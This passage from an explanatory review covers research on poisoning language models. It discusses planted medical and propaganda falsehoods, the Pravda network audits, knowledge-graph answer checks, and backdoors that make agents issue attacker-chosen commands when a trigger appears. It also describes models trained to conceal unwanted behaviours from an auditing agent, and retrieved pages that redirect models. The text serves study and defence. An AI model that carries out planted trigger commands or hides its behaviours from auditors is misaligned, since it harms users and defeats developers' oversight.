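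The distinction also affects how the attack would scale. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They kept the poison rate at 0.001%, which assumes that the effect depends on the poison's share of the data. That is reasonable for a general decline in quality, which Halder and colleagues also found to depend on the poison rate. If a specific claim behaves more like a backdoor, 2,000 articles might have much the same effect in the larger corpus. Alber and colleagues did not track individual claims, so their experiment cannot settle this.

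*Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), by contrast, describes planting chosen biomedical falsehoods in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. The tests covered 1,025 such falsehoods, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks did not suffer. But editing weights requires access to the finished model, and the results don't show how many web pages would have the same effect.

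Alber and colleagues' poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, as expected from the earlier experiments. To detect the poison, developers would have to test the topics that attackers are likely to choose, with questions that invite the false answer.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their method flags medical statements in an answer that aren't supported by a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that links items such as drugs, diseases and symptoms.

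*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the results. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, a measure called recall (*R*). It had an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines recall with precision (*P*), the share of flagged content that really is harmful:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

These two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm.

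False alarms would probably be more common in ordinary use, where a smaller share of the content is harmful. If half of the test passages were harmful, for example, the check would have flagged about 22% of the harmless ones. In a set of 100 answers of which 7 are harmful, it would catch 6 of those but also flag about 21 harmless answers. That may be acceptable if a flag only sends an answer for review, but not if it blocks the answer.

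The knowledge-graph check can catch a claim planted in pretraining that Recall Rewrite might miss. Because the graph is independent of the model, the check can expose the claim regardless of the stage at which it entered, and whether the model treats it as true, repeats it or has just taken it from a web page.

But somebody has to maintain a reliable graph for the subject. That is realistic for established facts about drugs and diseases, but much harder for recent events, which a graph may not yet contain. Synthetic-document training planted false claims about recent events fairly easily. A preference for one company's vaccine over another's might not be a checkable fact.

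### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is the main real-world test of these ideas. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it started in April 2022 and had spread at least 207 provably false claims by March 2025. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for crawlers and chatbots than for human readers, a practice some researchers call "LLM grooming".

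*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit in which NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. NewsGuard put each claim to each chatbot in three prompts, one innocent, one leading and one openly malign, which gave 450 answers. According to the copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, 33.55% of the answers repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did not address it.

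The audit of four chatbots mentioned near the start, which found a much lower figure of 5%, was a response to this report. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticise NewsGuard in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* for not publishing its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also write that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters and counted some answers as disinformation even though they had flagged the claim.

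For their own test, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, several times each, from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 referred to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those 34 came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the Pravda site to support the false claim. The references appeared in answers to narrow prompts, which came from NewsGuard or were written by the researchers to match obscure Pravda stories, and not in answers to prompts about widely debunked claims.

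Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find little except propaganda. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its influence would show up across all kinds of prompts.

The concentration on narrow prompts fits both explanations, because a claim planted in training data should also take hold first on obscure topics, where the model has little competing knowledge. Timing is better evidence for retrieval. One of the Pravda stories behind the prompts dates from 17 March 2025 and the test took place on 22 April, which left hardly any time for a developer to train a model on the story and release it.

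The 17 false answers that did not rely on a Pravda link could have come from other websites, a tendency to agree with the prompt, hallucination or training data. Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination unlikely, since several chatbots gave false answers to the same prompts, but they acknowledge that they did not test every alternative. An audit of finished chatbots can't easily separate these causes, though asking the same questions with web search switched off would help.

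Two audits from 2026 found higher rates than theirs. In one, described in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos studied claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. The other, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage.

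| Audit | Answers | Subject of the questions | Share repeating or supporting the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 450 | 15 false claims, in three kinds of prompt | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 416 | A mixture of well-known and obscure claims | 5% |
| Demos, 2026 | About 3,000 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | 256 | Contested topics in data voids | 70% and 71% |

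These figures don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions, models and definitions. The Global Disinformation Index, for example, counted contested claims as well as false ones. But the highest rate comes from the audit limited to data voids, as we would expect from Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. None of the figures is an estimate of how often an ordinary user receives a false answer, because all the questions were based on known propaganda.

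A rough calculation suggests that training on the network's English-language articles has not led models to believe many of its individual claims. DFRLab counted about 40,000 of these articles in Common Crawl. If every article repeated one of the 207 false claims, each claim would appear in fewer than 200 articles on average, before any filtering. In the synthetic-document experiments, models typically came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents about it, mixed with far less other text. A few of the network's claims could appear in far more articles than average, and a claim about something unknown to the model might need fewer documents.

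Some developers try to keep propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language text on politically sensitive topics. They believe they were the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda in this way.

### Slants from a whole country's press

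Propaganda may still influence models through their training data, even though the evidence that the Pravda network has done so is weak. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies, including searches of open training corpora, pretraining experiments and audits of commercial models. They conclude that government control of the media already affects what models write, through their training data. Models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, so the researchers investigated the mechanism in a case study of Chinese media.

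State media can make up a much larger share of training data than the poison did in any of the experiments above. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that such articles account for up to 17.8% of web text in Uyghur. With so little other material in the language, ordinary training would teach a model the government's view even if no one targeted the model.

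This is a slant in tone and emphasis across many subjects that a country's press built up over years. It shows that sustained one-sided text affects models, but it doesn't show that an outsider could get one false statement into a model's weights.

### Why retrieval may be cheaper than training

Writing false text is cheap, whether it is meant for pretraining data or for a chatbot's search results. Alber and colleagues generated 2,000 articles for $5. Getting the text to the model is harder. To plant a claim through pretraining, an attacker must get enough copies past the crawler and the filters to outweigh conflicting text in the rest of the corpus, and the effect must survive post-training. The attacker must also wait for a developer to train and release a new model. By contrast, a page that a chatbot finds while searching can affect its answer on the day the page appears, and one page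 may be enough if the search finds little else.

The model's task is also easier because the answer is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to learn a lasting link between a subject and an answer. Ovadia and colleagues found that supplying retrieved passages was far more effective than training on ten paraphrases of each one. The reversal curse is also hardly an obstacle when the statement is in the prompt.

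Relying on retrieval has drawbacks for the attacker. It works only on chatbots that search, and only when the page ranks well for the user's question, which is unlikely on subjects with good coverage. The chatbot may name the page as its source, so a reader can judge it and the provider can block it. Slocum and colleagues also found that, when challenged, models abandoned beliefs supplied in a prompt more often than beliefs planted by fine-tuning. A claim in the weights needs no source and remains after the original pages are gone. For most propaganda, though, a persuasive answer to one question is probably enough.

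*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) warns that a retrieved web page or clinical note may also contain instructions that change what a model does. It says this is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools already in use.

The Global Disinformation Index suggests keeping a regularly updated list of hostile state-run sites that chatbots should exclude from their searches. Developers could also exclude these sites from training data, as TildeOpen's developers did with sanctioned sites. The list would miss claims that have spread to other websites, and it would not fill the data void. Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling the void with reliable reporting. This would give chatbots something better to retrieve, and later models would have a competing answer to learn once crawlers had collected the reporting.

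## Behaviours planted as written statements

A poisoner can plant a behaviour by planting a false claim about what to do. If training documents state that a certain cue calls for a certain command, a model may learn the claim and later issue the command when the cue appears. Hu and colleagues showed that this can work on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. A poisoned agent's commands can do harm even if nobody believes what it writes.

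They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text each, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents, starting with supervised fine-tuning on about 135,000 examples, half of them command-line work, plus about 15,000 safety examples. Next came preference training and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks. The attack succeeded if the agent issued an attacker-chosen command when the trigger was present.

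The researchers trained some of the models on declarations, which state the rule linking the trigger to the command, and others on demonstrations, which show an assistant following the rule. They also compared a trigger that can occur in ordinary use with a rare one that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it.

### Stating the rule worked better than showing it

These are the results for the largest model after all the post-training, averaged over three runs:

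| Trigger | Poison | Prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurs in ordinary use | Declarations | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Occurs in ordinary use | Demonstrations | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare | Declarations | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Rare | Demonstrations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One success in 32 attempts is enough for an attacker who needs the command to run only once. By either measure, declarations do far better than demonstrations. If the attempts were independent, a 1.8% success rate would produce at least one success on about 44% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the rare trigger must have worked repeatedly on a few prompts and not at all on most.

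The ordinary trigger worked equally well in forms that did not appear in the poisoned data, so the model had evidently learned a general rule, much as a model that has learned a fact can use it to answer a new question. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. Their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With declarations and the ordinary trigger, the share of prompts with at least one success was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. All three had the same amount of poison, so the amount does not explain the difference. In Graf and colleagues' experiment on slanted claims, by contrast, larger models were given more poison. But results varied widely between runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model, and three sizes are too few to predict what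 would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

### Smaller doses

The full 0.1% of poison came to 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts, with one run per amount, using declarations, the rare trigger and the largest model. The share of prompts with at least one success fell from 20.0% at the full amount to 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500, though the slight rise is probably noise. At 2,500 documents, the per-attempt success rate was 0.07%, or roughly 22 successes in 32,000 attempts. Clean models never issued the command, so the effect is real, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

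Five further runs used only 250 documents, the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, and none produced any successes. But these documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. The run with 2,500 documents is closer to the gibberish backdoor in token count, with about 500,000 tokens compared with 420,000. Souly and colleagues' models reliably produced gibberish after training on those 420,000 tokens, but they had not been through post-training.

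The type of behaviour may also explain some of the difference. Any random string counts as gibberish, but the agent has to reproduce one particular command. That command is new content, like the mother tongue of an invented person, so the model has to learn a fact as well as a cue. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attack could plant behaviours other than reproducing a memorised string, such as writing a different flaw into each program.

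### Habits and beliefs

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach an agent a response pattern, while declarations teach it a belief. Clean post-training contains many examples of how to respond to requests, which may overwrite the pattern, but nothing that corrects the belief. The agent can therefore still use the belief when choosing what to do.

This is plausible, but the measurements don't show a pattern being overwritten. With demonstrations and the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate was 0.0% after pretraining, 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 3.2% at the end of training. The first figure is hard to interpret because the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test. Fine-tuning may have erased a strong pattern, or the model may never have learned one that carried over to a new format. An outside attacker doesn't know which format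 the developer will use, which handicaps demonstrations but not prose. The declarations were also written in a wider range of styles, which could account for part of their advantage.

The researchers counted commands and did not measure belief. A model might issue a command on cue without being able to state the rule behind it.

Zhang and colleagues' earlier results complicate this further, because they show that clean training doesn't erase every demonstrated pattern. All their poison consisted of demonstrations in the form of conversations, yet their gibberish backdoor and slanted comparisons survived post-training.

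### Why the slanted claims faded

Fine-tuning removed most of the preference for one carmaker over another that Graf and colleagues had planted. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' explanation, even though such a preference seems more like a belief than a habit. Graf and colleagues planted it through questions followed by answers, and poison in that form should fade if the explanation is right. Even Graf and colleagues' plainest layout, which had no speaker labels, kept the question and the answer. They did not try planting the same preference through ordinary prose.

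The two experiments differ in other ways that could matter as much, including the variety of their texts. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short texts, whereas Hu and colleagues' declarations made up roughly half a million different documents at a poison rate of 0.1%. That variety may have helped the rule carry over to conversations after post-training. Slocum and colleagues likewise found that synthetic documents implanted false beliefs better than plain explanatory text of the same total length.

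Model size is a less likely explanation. Among Graf and colleagues' models, which had up to 1.3 billion weights, the larger ones kept less of the slant. Hu and colleagues tested models in part of the same size range and found that the larger ones kept more of the backdoor, so something other than size must account for the opposite trends.

The studies also scored behaviour differently. Graf and colleagues compared the probabilities of two answers, whereas Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 chances to do something a clean model never does. Allowing 32 attempts can reveal a very weak effect, which matters for the rare trigger. It can't explain the result for the ordinary trigger, where the agent issued the command in half of individual attempts.

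Finally, many web pages comparing Citroen with Renault contradict the poison, but hardly any text contradicts an invented rule about a trigger. The rule is therefore more like a claim about an invented person than a claim that contradicts what the model knows, and Clemente and colleagues found claims about new subjects easier to learn. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' false comparisons of mountains and rivers survived even though ordinary text contradicts them.

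I think the most likely reasons are variety and the lack of opposing text, but an experiment would need to plant both a disputed and an undisputed claim, each as prose and as conversation, to separate their effects from that of the poison's form.

### Models that act on descriptions

The idea that a model can follow a rule it has only read about predates this attack. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers. The researchers then asked the model to reply as each chatbot, without mentioning what that chatbot was supposed to do.

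When the training data repeated one description of each chatbot 300 times, the model did the right task in at most 6% of cases, compared with 2% before fine-tuning. The researchers attributed the difference to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the model succeeded in 17% of cases. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions almost perfectly, but larger ones were better at acting on them. This may be why declarations worked better in Hu and colleagues' larger models.

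The task was harder when the model had to combine two facts, for instance that a company called Latent makes Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The best model then scored only 9%.

Declarations look less efficient than demonstrations on these figures. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 switch to German more than 80% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and the 17% is an average that includes harder tasks, such as giving a country's dialling code. Still, it suggests that an attacker who can poison fine-tuning data directly needs fewer examples with demonstrations, but that declarations work better when the behaviour must persist through a change of format and a good deal of later training.

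Later training can strengthen a rule that a model has learned from a description. In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward models for positive film reviews, with a reward about ten times larger for answering in German. Models that had trained on the description of Pangolin were soon answering in German 88% of the time, while models without the description never learned to answer in German. The models that did learn then tended to answer in German under other chatbots' names as well, so the behaviour no longer depended on the description.

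A description has much less influence when examples contradict it. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conversations in which the assistant refused to give medical advice, together with statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. They measured how far the statements changed the log-odds of answering rather than refusing:

shift = log(*p*_answer / *p*_refuse) with statements − log(*p*_answer / *p*_refuse) without them

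The average shift in the stated direction was 0.58. The paper equates this with a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance of answering, although the formula gives a rise from 1% to just under 2%. In a separate test on models with 330 million to 175 billion weights, the influence of such statements grew surprisingly little with size.

This fits one part of Hu and colleagues' explanation. Clean examples that paired the trigger with a harmless response would probably weaken a declared rule considerably, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to write them.

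Models trained on examples of a behaviour can also learn to describe it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to pick risky options could then describe themselves as risky. If a model can learn behaviour from a written rule and also learn to describe itself from examples of its behaviour, then the form of the training text isn't enough to tell whether an attacker has planted a fact or a behaviour.

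### Documents that change opinions but not actions

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports the opposite pattern. The researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect shrank as the test questions moved further from politics, but the training still changed the models' behaviour on a task that measured gender bias. Their synthetic documents on subjects such as factory farming, described earlier, changed only the models' answers to direct questions. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences affects later actions more readily than training on beliefs presented as facts.

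The two halves of that study covered different subjects, so form alone may not explain the contrast. The study also doesn't directly contradict Hu and colleagues, whose declarations state exactly which action the trigger calls for. A model trained on a document about conditions on factory farms has to infer what those conditions imply for some other task, and Berglund and colleagues' results suggest that each extra step of this kind makes success less likely.

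*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a similar difficulty. The researchers trained models on documents about which coding habits various authorities reward, and deliberately left out how models behave. In early experiments the models gave the intended answers to direct questions but often failed to use the information in tasks. To help the models use it, the researchers stopped mixing ordinary web text into the training data, among other changes. If ordinary text does make models less likely to use planted knowledge, it is even more surprising that Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked in a corpus that was 99.9% ordinary text.

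Clean training can apparently also undo values taught through documents, at least when the documents are few and come after pretraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of this compassion, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens, so the comparison favours the documents. Even so, the model trained on them lost its advantage after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

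With far more text, the effects can last. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion weights on about 500 billion tokens and added roughly 1% of synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. Their test offered a safe and an unsafe action in each of several thousand scenarios. These are the results on the questions that the documents were written to match:

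| Added documents | Unsafe choices after pretraining |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| AI systems choosing the safe action | 9% |
| AI systems choosing the unsafe action | 51% |

After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on safe documents chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with no added documents. The model trained on unsafe documents also ended up safer than the one with no added documents. One explanation the researchers consider is that early exposure to bad conduct makes that conduct easier to target in post-training. In some runs, adding the unsafe documents only towards the end of pretraining did cause lasting harm. An outside attacker would have trouble controlling that timing, and 1% of the corpus is ten times Hu and colleagues' highest poison rate.

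### Finding a rule the model has read

A behaviour planted through descriptions may be easier to discover than one planted through demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted the same 14 unwanted behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B by both methods, so the content was the same for each, unlike in the ICML study. One method used 40,000 documents describing the behaviour. The other used 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Both worked for every behaviour. The experiment did not test how little data would be enough, so these figures don't show which method needs less.

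The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behaviours and had an AI agent investigate them. The models trained on documents still admitted to the behaviours more readily than those trained on demonstrations. The agent's most effective tool had the model continue many varied pieces of plain text instead of answering as an assistant. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of document-trained models, but the tool helped much less with models trained on demonstrations.

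A developer could try the same approach on an agent poisoned with declarations, since a model that has learned the rule from prose may be able to state it in prose. It might not work at the lower poison rates Hu and colleagues used, because every training document in *AuditBench* described the behaviour. Hu and colleagues have more confidence in controls on the agent's actions, such as running it with few permissions, screening its commands and asking a person to approve risky ones. These controls apply to the command itself, so the developer doesn't need to know the trigger or how the attacker planted it.
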